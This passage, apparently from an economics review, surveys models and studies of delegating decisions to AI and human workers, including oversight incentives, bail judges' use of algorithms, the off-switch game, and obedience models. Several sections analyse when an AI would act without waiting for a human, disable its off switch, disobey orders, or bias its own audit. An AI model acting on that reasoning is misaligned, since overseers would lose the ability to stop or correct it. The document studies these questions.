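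In the initiative model, a principal would sometimes like to promise to investigate less, but nobody would believe her. A firm can make such a promise credible by installing a weaker AI system, because its staff know what the system can do, but the promise holds only until the firm upgrades the system.

Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI by who should decide and whether the principal would want a better system. The last column of the table gives an example of each, all with β = 0.5.

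| Type | Who should decide | Does a slightly better AI help the principal? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | Yes | α = 0.6, E = 0.4 |
| Augmentation AI | Worker | Yes | α = 0.9, E = 0.4, effort costs e² |
| Unreliable AI | AI | No | α = 0.6, E = 0.1 |
| Antagonistic AI | Worker | No | α = 0.9, E = 0.4 |

An "unreliable" AI is one that the principal deliberately makes worse than it could be, so that the worker stays alert. With an effort cost of e²/2, this is never the best choice, because the principal's payoff under AI authority first falls and then rises as E increases. She should therefore use either the best AI available or none. With other cost functions, a weakened AI can be the best option.

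An "antagonistic" AI makes suggestions that the worker particularly dislikes, and he works harder to avoid having to accept them. In the last row of the table, if half of the AI's suggestions were worth only 0.8 to the principal and 0.1 to the worker, he would raise his effort from 0.80 to 0.88, and her payoff would rise from 0.80 to 0.84. She would still get more with no AI. If effort costs e², so that the AI is worth having, the same bias leaves her payoff almost unchanged. The model also assumes that the worker never quits, but a real employer might have to pay people more to work with an antagonistic AI.

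### Telling the worker which cases are left

The worker in this model chooses his effort before he knows whether the AI has found anything, so he works less hard even in the cases where the principal needs him. If the AI ran first, she could let it decide whenever it found an answer and give him only the remaining cases. Knowing that the AI had found nothing, he would search as hard as he would without one, given an effort cost of e²/2. At a congruence of 0.9, she would get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, more than under any arrangement in the first table. At 0.6, she would get 0.76.

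This order of work requires an AI that reliably signals when it does not know the answer. In the model, an informed AI never makes a mistake. Real systems can be confidently wrong, so somebody has to check even the cases they seem to have solved.

### Doing the work or checking it

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task himself or delegate it to an AI. If he delegates, he chooses how hard to check the output, and he redoes the task himself if he finds an error. His employer sees the results but does not control how he produces them.

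They describe each worker by how cheaply he does the task by hand and how good he is at finding the AI's errors. Call the second ability v. In their main example, checking with effort s costs the worker s, and he detects an error with probability

(33) φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2vs)

He completes the task successfully 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 8 to him and failure costs him 6, so the difference between them is 14. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs him 1 and using the AI costs nothing. Delegating without checking then saves him 1 but lowers his chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4, so he would lose 0.4. Checking can make up for this. The AI is wrong 35 per cent of the time, and redoing a failed task brings him 0.75 × 14 − 1 = 9.5 on average. His total gain from delegating is

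(34) f(s) = 0.35 × 9.5 × φ(s) − s − 0.4

If he delegates a share d of his tasks, he gains d × f(s), so he delegates everything if the best achievable f(s) is positive and nothing if it is negative. According to a new calculation from these numbers, he switches between the two at a v of about 0.35.

| Checking ability v | What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
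|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Everything by hand | 75% | 3.50 | 7.20 |
| 0.36 | Delegates and checks | 74% | 3.52 | 7.05 |
| 1 | Delegates and checks | 81% | 4.35 | 8.78 |

The first two workers are almost equally good at finding errors, but one never uses the AI and the other always does. The second gains only 0.02 by delegating, and his employer loses 0.15. The employer gets 14 for a success and −12 for a failure, and bears 30 per cent of the worker's costs, so the employer cares more about results and less about effort than the worker does. When v is between 0.35 and about 0.39, the worker delegates although his employer would prefer him not to, and when v is higher, both gain from delegation.

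The switch is abrupt because the worker's gain is proportional to the share of tasks he delegates. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if each further increase in delegation is harder to fit into his work than the last, but some workers still delegate more than their employer wants.

### How a better AI can lower the employer's payoff

A worker who cannot detect the AI's errors at all, with everything else unchanged, does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time. If an upgrade raises this to 70 per cent, delegating brings him 0.70 × 14 − 6 = 3.8, compared with 3.5 by hand, so he delegates. The chance of success then falls from 75 to 70 per cent, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The AI makes the employer worse off when its success rate is between about 68 and 74 per cent. Below that range the worker does not use it, and above it both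 of them gain.

In this example, the worker saves all the effort of doing the task by hand, while the employer bears most of the loss from failure. This creates a problem even though nobody makes a mistake or trusts the AI too much. Huang and colleagues find that the problem spreads to more workers if they overestimate how accurate the AI is.

They also illustrate how to estimate the model's parameters, using data on one clinician from an earlier radiology dataset. In 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings 17 times alone and 15 times with the AI's help, and the AI alone did so 14 times. Using the AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, but the example shows why an overworked clinician and a hospital might judge the same tool differently.

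Employers can respond by training workers to spot errors. Huang and colleagues find that this is usually a cheaper way to bring workers up to standard than making them faster at manual work. Employers can also pay workers for checking if they can observe it. In the model, this reduces the number of workers whose use of AI harms the employer, but it can lower the employer's payoff from some workers. Suppose the employer pays a worker with a v of 0.3 a reward of 0.2 for each unit of checking. He then delegates and checks instead of doing everything by hand, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.9.

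### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Employers often see only whether the final answer was right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies what happens if pay depends on that alone. A worker reviews an AI's answers and can catch errors with effort. When the AI is almost always right, he earns nearly as much by approving everything as by checking carefully.

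Suppose the human catches an error with probability e at a cost to himself of e²/2, and the employer pays him R for each correct answer. Raising e increases his expected pay at a rate of R times the AI's error rate, so he sets e equal to that product. To make him catch half the errors, the employer has to pay 5 per correct answer if the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, and 50 if it errs 1 per cent of the time. Spot checks don't solve the problem, because most of the answers the employer inspects would have been right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that under any pay rule based only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

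Their solution is for the employer to plant a wrong AI answer in, say, 5 per cent of tasks and pay the worker a bonus of 10 each time he corrects one. His effort is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 however good the AI is, and the bonus costs 0.25 per task on average. The scheme works only if he cannot tell planted errors from ordinary answers. Employers can reuse the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but may be scarce, or alter correct answers, which is easier but may produce errors unlike the AI's own.

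*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how firms might respond if they pay only for results. According to this research, a rational firm may delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last option corresponds to the unreliable AI of Athey and colleagues, except that the worker in their model stops looking for projects, while the worker here stops checking answers. The article also recommends systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look for errors.

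### Paying people for independent judgement

A person who can accept an AI's answer with one click may do so even when he knows he would do better himself. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive when this is rational. Let q_AI and q_H be the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, c the effort of working out an answer, and D the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. He accepts the AI's answer if

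(35) q_AI ≥ q_H − c/D

If a right answer pays 10 more than a wrong one and thinking costs 1, he will accept an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than he is. Better explanations or more training would not change this, because he already knows how accurate both of them are. A bonus m for each right answer that he works out himself changes the condition to

(36) q_AI ≥ q_H + (mq_H − c)/D

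If the bonus m equals c/q_H, the last term is zero and the person relies on their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more accurate. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time would need a bonus of 1.25c.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Each person saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then either accepted the answer or chose one without help. One group earned 6 pence per correct image. A second earned 3 pence per correct image, plus 3 more if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third earned the same 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen the correct answer themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

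| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Correct where the AI usually beats people | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Declined the AI's answer, then gave the same one | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

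The bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but hardly changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in overall accuracy, but these are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which an ordinary comparison between groups of 60 people could not distinguish from chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives roughly 15 correct images per person in that group, compared with 16 without a bonus and 17 with a bonus on every image. An employer who needs many answers quickly might therefore prefer no bonus to the targeted one.

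Some participants admitted that they had declined the AI's answer only to collect the bonus, then entered the same answer themselves. The figures in the table overstate this gaming because they would also count anyone who thought about the image and agreed with the AI. Still, a bonus for independent judgement is hard to administer when the person has already seen the advice.

### How judges use algorithmic advice

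Evidence from courts suggests that judges tend to keep deciding for themselves, whereas these models predict that people will defer to AI too readily. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who received such advice followed it 70 per cent of the time, and they made no fewer errors about reoffending than judges who received none.

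A judge who follows a recommendation might have made the same decision without it, so the 70 per cent overstates the tool's influence. Several studies in the review report frequent overrides, and one from Virginia found that the advice had less effect on sentencing over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little sign so far that judges use the tools as a substitute for thinking. Their evidence comes mostly from the United States and from simple scoring formulas. Judges might respond differently to a system that writes out persuasive reasons.

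Holstein and colleagues' model suggests one reason why judges might differ from people classifying images. A judge has to hear the case anyway, so forming an opinion takes little extra effort. If c in (35) is close to zero, he has no reason to accept advice he thinks is worse than his own judgement.

It is harder to measure whether overriding an algorithm helps, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see whether he would have committed a crime after release. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed methods to deal with this problem in bail decisions. It found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

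The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, even though such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct. This explanation is tentative because the sample included only 62 judges.

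The finding weakens the argument for human authority in the model of Athey and colleagues, where a worker overrides the AI's suggestion only when he has learned something. Most of the bail judges seem to have overridden the algorithm without knowing anything useful. A principal who expects this should give the AI the decision at a higher congruence than (32) suggests, unless she can identify the few people whose overrides are good.

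An override can also correct a poor algorithm. An analysis of the field trial found that the tool misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own, and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail. The review also describes a study by Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Outcomes improved when an algorithm replaced their decisions only where such mistakes occur. Whether replacing all decisions improved outcomes depended on how one weighs jail against crime. In his study, dividing the decisions between judges and the algorithm therefore worked best.

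### What following advice does for the person who follows it

An AI recommendation can change the consequences a decision has for the person who makes it, even if it tells them nothing new. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for some decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may find the decision easier to defend if the algorithm also recommended release.

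Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. So people who follow an algorithm more often are not necessarily using it better.

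Conversely, people can benefit from an algorithm without following its advice closely. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where workers decide which families to investigate. In the experiment, outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm's risk scores, but they did not direct more investigations towards children with higher scores. Instead, they used other information to make better choices in other respects. Judging the tool by how often workers followed it would have missed this benefit.

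### Advice people underuse and effort they save

People can rely on an AI too much and too little at the same time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the effort models predict. But they also adjusted their answers too little in response to the AI's findings, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they distrusted the AI.

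This combination is bad for a principal who leaves the decision to a person, because that person investigates less but still gives his own opinion too much weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* finds that the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the rest. This is close to the arrangement calculated above, in which the worker sees only the cases the AI has not solved.

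People may not like giving up the cases where the AI is confident. In a pricing experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), between 45 and 86 per cent of participants adopted an algorithm, depending on the version and the round. Adoption was consistently higher when the algorithm only recommended prices than when it set them, and it fell over time, especially when the algorithm set the prices. Some of this preference is sensible, since a person can ignore a bad recommendation. But it also fits the earlier finding that people will give up money to keep a decision right, and a firm that automates the confident cases takes that right away from its staff in those cases.

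## When it is rational to defer to an AI whose aims are uncertain

In the model of Athey and colleagues, an informed AI always picks the principal's favourite project. A principal who buys a real system cannot be sure what it will pursue, and older models of delegation don't help her much because they assume she knows the agent's bias. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat the AI's aims as another uncertainty. Their principal weighs the AI's accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the facts), its values (how close its aims are to hers) and its reach (the range of decisions and options open to it). They point out that people already make this kind of trade-off when they use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

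### Delegating every decision

Herrmann and colleagues first ask when a principal should be willing to leave any decision whatever to an agent. Suppose that an AI has exactly her aims and differs only in its beliefs. By a theorem from earlier work by Dorst and others, she should delegate everything if and only if she "totally trusts" the AI. This means that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

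(37) E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

where E is her own expectation. If she learned only that the AI expected a project to earn at least 5 million, she would have to expect at least 5 million too.

An overconfident AI fails this test. For example, an AI that puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent on days when the true chance is 70 per cent would pay 0.8 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and lose 0.1 on average.

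Underconfidence does less harm. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the AI puts the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent, and the principal is convinced that it always rains after the higher forecast and never after the lower one. Without a forecast, she would put the chance at 50 per cent. She can let the AI decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the price. If the bet costs between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI takes it only when it is going to rain. It always takes cheaper bets and never takes more expensive ones, as she would have done on her own.

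She still should not leave every decision to this AI. Suppose a bet costs 0.9 but is void if the forecast is 40 per cent. She would take it and gain 0.1 half the time, while the AI would refuse it, because at a 60 per cent chance of rain it expects to lose 0.3. The condition removes every case where the AI's forecast would have helped her and leaves only the case where they disagree.

The same construction explains why delegating everything is so demanding when the AI's aims are uncertain as well as its beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational only if the principal expects to agree with the AI in every case she considers possible. If she learned the AI's beliefs and aims and then preferred one option to another, the AI would have to prefer that option too. A single exception rules out delegating everything, because in some possible decision only that exception matters.

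The proof assumes that such tailored decisions are available. Organisations do face choices similar to a bet that depends on the AI's own forecast, though the bet itself may look artificial. Suppose headquarters thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a purchasing system favours one supplier. On a typical batch of orders, the system saves 10 if it is unbiased and costs 40 if it is biased, so delegating brings 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 on average. Headquarters must also choose an auditor for the purchases, either the system itself or an outsider who would recover the 40 lost to bias. The choice of auditor matters only if the system is biased, in which case the system would choose itself. Leaving this choice to the system can therefore never help and costs 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average, so headquarters should delegate the purchasing but choose the auditor itself.

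### Delegating one kind of decision

A principal who delegates only certain decisions needs the AI to do better on those decisions, on average, than she would. In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, the AI has better information than the principal but different aims. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Whoever decides can open it, which gives the principal the contents, or leave it closed, which gives her nothing. If she decides herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average.

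The agent learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared her aims, he would leave the box closed only when he had ruled out the 8, and she would get 2.33 on average. But he values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. With the bias of +4, he opens every box, and she gets 2. With the bias of −3, he opens the box only when he has ruled out the −5, and she gets 1.83. Deferring to him therefore gives her an average of 1.92. She would get 2 by always opening the box herself, so she should not defer. The paper's total for his gains leaves out two of his correct decisions, but its conclusion is the same.

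A new calculation from these numbers shows how much misalignment the principal can tolerate. A bias between −1.5 and +1 does not change the agent's choices. If she is unsure whether his bias is in this range or is one of the two large ones, she should delegate unless she thinks a large bias is at least 80 per cent likely.

An AI's reach can matter even if it has the same beliefs and aims as the principal. An automated negotiator, for example, may make deals that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with five boxes, of which the principal can encounter three and the AI all five.

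| Box | Equally likely contents | Average if opened | Decision | Who may face it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave closed | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Open | AI only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Open | AI only |

They compare the two by a score,

(38) S = L − G

where L is the average amount lost in opened boxes plus the winnings missed in closed ones, G is the average amount won, and a lower score is better. The principal's score is 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11 and the AI's is 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57, so she should delegate.

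The example also shows that an agent with different aims can be worth using. Herrmann and colleagues add that the principal would still delegate if the agent charged a fee smaller than the margin between them. This margin is larger in score than in money, because the score counts a missed win as a loss. The difference in scores is 1.46, but the principal earns 0.67 per box on her own and 1.90 through the AI, a difference of only 1.23. At a fee of 1.30, the score would still favour delegation, although she would earn less than on her own.

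Greater reach can also make delegation worse. If boxes 4 and 5 had the same contents as box 3, the AI would decide exactly as she would, but her average would fall to 0.40 and she should act for herself. But even an agent who tries to harm her can be worth using if his worst option is better for her than her own best option.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have consistent preferences and maximise expected utility. They concede that real AI systems may not, since a neural network's preferences can shift with the context. The principal also needs an estimate of how likely each bias is, which the theory uses but does not supply.

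### When an AI should leave the last word to a person

Deciding whether people can stop an AI is like choosing an auditor, because the decision matters most when the AI is wrong. An AI with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether an AI that is unsure of its objective would behave differently.

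The AI's purpose in their game is to maximise the human's payoff, but it does not know what an action would be worth to her. It moves first, and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead or switches the AI off.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the human knows the value and never makes a mistake, waiting yields 7, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. In general, if U is the value of the action, the AI's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two moves, is

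(39) Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

which is 6 in the example. It can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks that the action might be good and might be bad. The human's decision is then worth waiting for, as any free and reliable information would be.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

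(40) 7(1 − ε) − 6ε = 7 − 13ε

The AI should therefore stop deferring once ε exceeds 6/13, or about 46 per cent. The limit falls quickly as the AI becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for an infallible human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

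An AI that is certain what it should do has no reason to defer to a person who has any chance of making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the child is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

They also model a person who errs less often when more is at stake. She lets an action of value U go ahead with probability π(U) = 1/[1 + exp(−U/β)], where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27 per cent of the time but lets the bad one through only 12 per cent of the time, and waiting yields 4.4. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

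(41) Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that she overrides the AI's best guess. The first term is large if the AI is unsure and her decision responds strongly to what the action is worth. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if she overrode it at random.

If the human approves everything without checking, the AI has no reason to wait for her. In the first example, waiting would then yield 1, the same as acting at once. If she checks properly with probability E and otherwise approves, waiting yields an expected payoff of 1 + 6E. At E = 0.1, the AI would go ahead without her if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 0.6.

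Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI is less useful if its designers make it as uncertain as possible so that it always asks. Suppose an action is good 99 per cent of the time and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. An AI that knows this acts at once, with an expected payoff of 9.7. If it has been designed to put the chance that the action is good at 50 per cent, it asks first, and the expected payoff falls to 8.9. In their simulations, the loss is greater when the AI has more actions to choose from.

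The result also depends on the human being the AI's only source of information. If the AI could disable the switch and then find out the action's value for itself, it would get the full 7, which is more than 7 − 13ε for any error rate above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give the AI an incentive to disable the switch.

### Obedience over many orders

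In the off-switch game, the AI starts with a given degree of uncertainty. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an AI that learns what a person wants from her orders. Each action has several features, such as a supplier's price and speed of delivery, and the person values an action by a weighted sum of these features. She knows the weights but sometimes gives the wrong order. After each order, the AI can obey or do something else.

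Milli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes errs, an AI that makes the best use of her past orders does better for her than one that always obeys. It learns the weights from the whole series of orders and can then correct her occasional mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. If she errs often, its eventual advantage over an AI that always obeys is larger, but takes longer to reach because her orders are less informative.

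The off-switch game is less reassuring when the AI can learn, because an AI that learns well loses the uncertainty that gave it a reason to defer. That does no harm if what it has learned is true, but the AI can check this only against its own model.

### When the AI's beliefs are wrong

In the earlier example, the action is good with probability 0.7. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting for her yields 5.7 on average. An AI that wrongly puts the probability at 0.99 expects 9.7 from acting at once and 8.9 from waiting, so it acts, which actually yields an average of 1. An AI that greatly overestimates how often she errs also acts when it should wait. The off-switch result therefore gives people much less protection against an overconfident AI than against one that knows how unsure it ought to be.

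The error can also lie in what the AI's model leaves out. Suppose a manager can choose among three suppliers, one worst on both price and speed, one in the middle on both, and one best on both. She orders from the middle one because the best one pollutes a river. No weighting of price and speed makes the middle supplier the best choice, so an AI that models only those two factors will treat her order as a mistake and override it, however unsure it is about the weights.

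In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that an AI whose model lacks relevant features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. An AI whose model has extra, irrelevant features is more obedient, and it still learns to improve on the human's orders. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

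"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also recommends learning by maximum likelihood, a simple method that picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. An AI that uses this method obeys her first order whenever some set of weights could justify it, and its choices do not depend on how error-prone it assumes she is. The method that would be best if the AI's model were correct has neither property.

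The AI can use the first of these properties to check whether its model is missing a feature. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and calculates how often it would have obeyed each one if that had been the only order it had seen. If it would noticeably often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, an AI with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The check works only if the missing feature influences the early orders. For example, if the manager has no polluting suppliers to choose from in the first ten orders, the AI cannot detect that its model leaves out pollution.

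Two later papers keep the off-switch game but change what the AI assumes about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes it a game of incomplete information, in which chance draws the action's value and the AI cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first signals her preferences, and the AI uses the signal to estimate what she wants. If she is fully rational, the AI never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the AI leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

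But uncertainty is only a necessary condition. In the table above, an AI that assigns a 10 per cent chance to harm still acts alone if the human errs more than 18 per cent of the time. In the supplier example, uncertainty about the weights on price and speed would not have helped unless the AI was also uncertain whether other things mattered.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the relationship between a company and an employee. Employees have their own interests, such as the private benefits in Aghion and Tirole's model, which can conflict with the company's. They argue that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with the person it serves. Misalignment arises because nobody can specify in advance an objective that rewards the right behaviour in every situation, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every event. Hadfield-Menell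 and Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in 2019, treating a stated objective as an incomplete contract.

Contracts with employees have gaps too, but much besides the contract guides what employees do. Suppose a courier's contract says only that he earns a fixed sum per parcel. He could finish sooner by throwing parcels over garden walls, but he knows he shouldn't, because customers would complain, somebody might be legally liable for the damage, and he would be ashamed. If he is unsure about an unusual delivery, he can ring the office. A routing system that maximises parcels delivered per hour has only that objective to guide it, and it gives no weight to damaged parcels unless somebody has built in the other considerations.

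The off switch resembles a residual right in Grossman and Hart's sense, since it lets the human decide in cases that the objective does not provide for. Like a board's right to refuse, its value depends on whether its holder notices such a case in time.

Unlike the routing system, a language model has learned from text how people usually behave, so it can often work out the unwritten rule. But its developer's training influences how much weight the model gives the rule against the user's instructions, and the organisation that uses the model may have wanted a different balance.

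### What a supplier's training rules out

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) studies how far an organisation can move a model away from its supplier's choices. Park distinguishes three levels of control. The supplier trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, the organisation writes prompts and designs workflows, and the user asks questions. The organisation and its users can work only within the limits the supplier has set. Park calls the range of recommendations the model can still give within those limits the behavioural feasible set.

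In the formal version, a model that has to choose between two options normally picks the cautious one with probability p₀. The supplier's training allows its behaviour to move only a limited distance κ from this starting point, and Park measures the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The organisation can turn the model's majority recommendation around only if

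(42) κ ≥ ½ ln[1/(4p₀(1 − p₀))]

The required distance is 0.51 when p₀ is 0.9, 1.61 when it is 0.99, and 2.76 when it is 0.999. A model that almost always gives the same advice should therefore be very hard to persuade.

Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas about safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, customers' autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing while it monitors the contamination or halt production to find the source. Each model answered each dilemma 50 times in a neutral version and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding profit, a threat of bankruptcy, and competitors who had already taken the less cautious option. A model's choice counts as a reversal if it chose the cautious option at least half the time in the neutral version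 but less than half the time under pressure.

Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and its developer's values. The others were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Model | Dilemmas where it started out cautious | Reversals under pressure | Average share of cautious answers in those dilemmas, before and under pressure |
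|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 | 58% → 43% |
| Llama after training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 | 92% → 82% |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 | 100% → 74% |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 | 100% → 98% |

The best evidence that training caused the difference comes from the two versions of Llama, which share an architecture and answered the same questions. Training made the model more cautious at the outset and much less likely to reverse. Models from different suppliers also differed on third-party welfare, such as conditions at a foreign factory, where GPT reversed in 78 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent. Neither reversed on physical safety or honesty.

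The last column of the table only partly supports Park's conclusion that training leaves a model much less able to change its recommendation. Pressure reduced GPT's share of cautious answers by 26 percentage points, compared with 15 for untrained Llama. Llama reversed more often largely because it started near 50 per cent, where a small shift is enough to change the recommendation. A model that has not learned to follow instructions may also answer such questions almost at random, in which case its reversals are not evidence of useful flexibility.

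The tests also leave open whether better prompts would work. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the pressure was a sentence or two that gave little reason to think the less cautious option was right. Small changes in wording sometimes made a large difference. When a form could include an extra item of personal data, GPT always recommended making it optional under two kinds of pressure, but never did so when the pressure was that competitors had made it compulsory. A manager who explained the circumstances in full might get a different answer more often than these figures suggest.

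The evidence about the commercial models is indirect, since Park could not compare them with untrained versions or observe κ. All four models were small, and the main analysis excludes Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the questions. Rigidity is also not always a defect, since many people outside the food company would be glad that a threat of bankruptcy did not change the advice about contamination.

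In a second study, the two versions of Llama ranked the claims of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, 50 times each. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. Yet its average weights were almost as unequal as before. A firm that used either version without testing it would adopt priorities it had not chosen.

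### Who writes the menu

A manager who uses an AI system still signs off on the decision. But Park, drawing on Aghion and Tirole, argues that the system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and describing the trade-offs between them, much as a chief executive can by choosing which acquisition to show the board. If the AI lists three ways to cut costs and leaves out the two best, the manager has no reason to think anything is missing unless she already knows about them.

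This reverses the roles in Holmström's delegation problem, because the supplier's training helps determine what is on the list and the principal chooses from it. She can regain some control by adding her own options or by asking a second system with different training, but both take some of the time the AI was meant to save. Park's experiments do not measure this influence, because every dilemma already named both options. A direct test would be to ask models to draw up the list themselves and check which reasonable options they leave out.

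Park recommends that organisations test a model on the kinds of decisions they make before they rely on it, and again after each update, since the supplier may have changed the model's priorities. These tests would also give a principal some of the estimates she needs to use Herrmann and colleagues' framework. If the tests show that a model will endorse very few options, Park advises against letting it rank them.

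Organisations may be tempted to delegate the decisions where the AI supplier's values matter most. Park suggests that managers who disagree about safety and speed, or about whose jobs to protect, may hand the question to an AI because its recommendation ends the argument. If managers lose practice in settling such conflicts themselves, they will find it harder to change supplier.

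## Track records, reversal costs and withdrawn authority with AI agents

In the initiative model, a principal may give up the right to decide because the agent then searches harder. An AI agent needs no such encouragement if it searches just as hard for a principal who can overrule it. If the chances that the agent (e) and the principal (E) become informed do not depend on who holds the right, keeping it gains her, as on the participation view:

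(43) Ee(1 − α)B

With α = 0.8, e = 0.9, E = 0.2 and B = 1, transferring the right would lower her expected payoff by 0.036, with no offsetting benefit.

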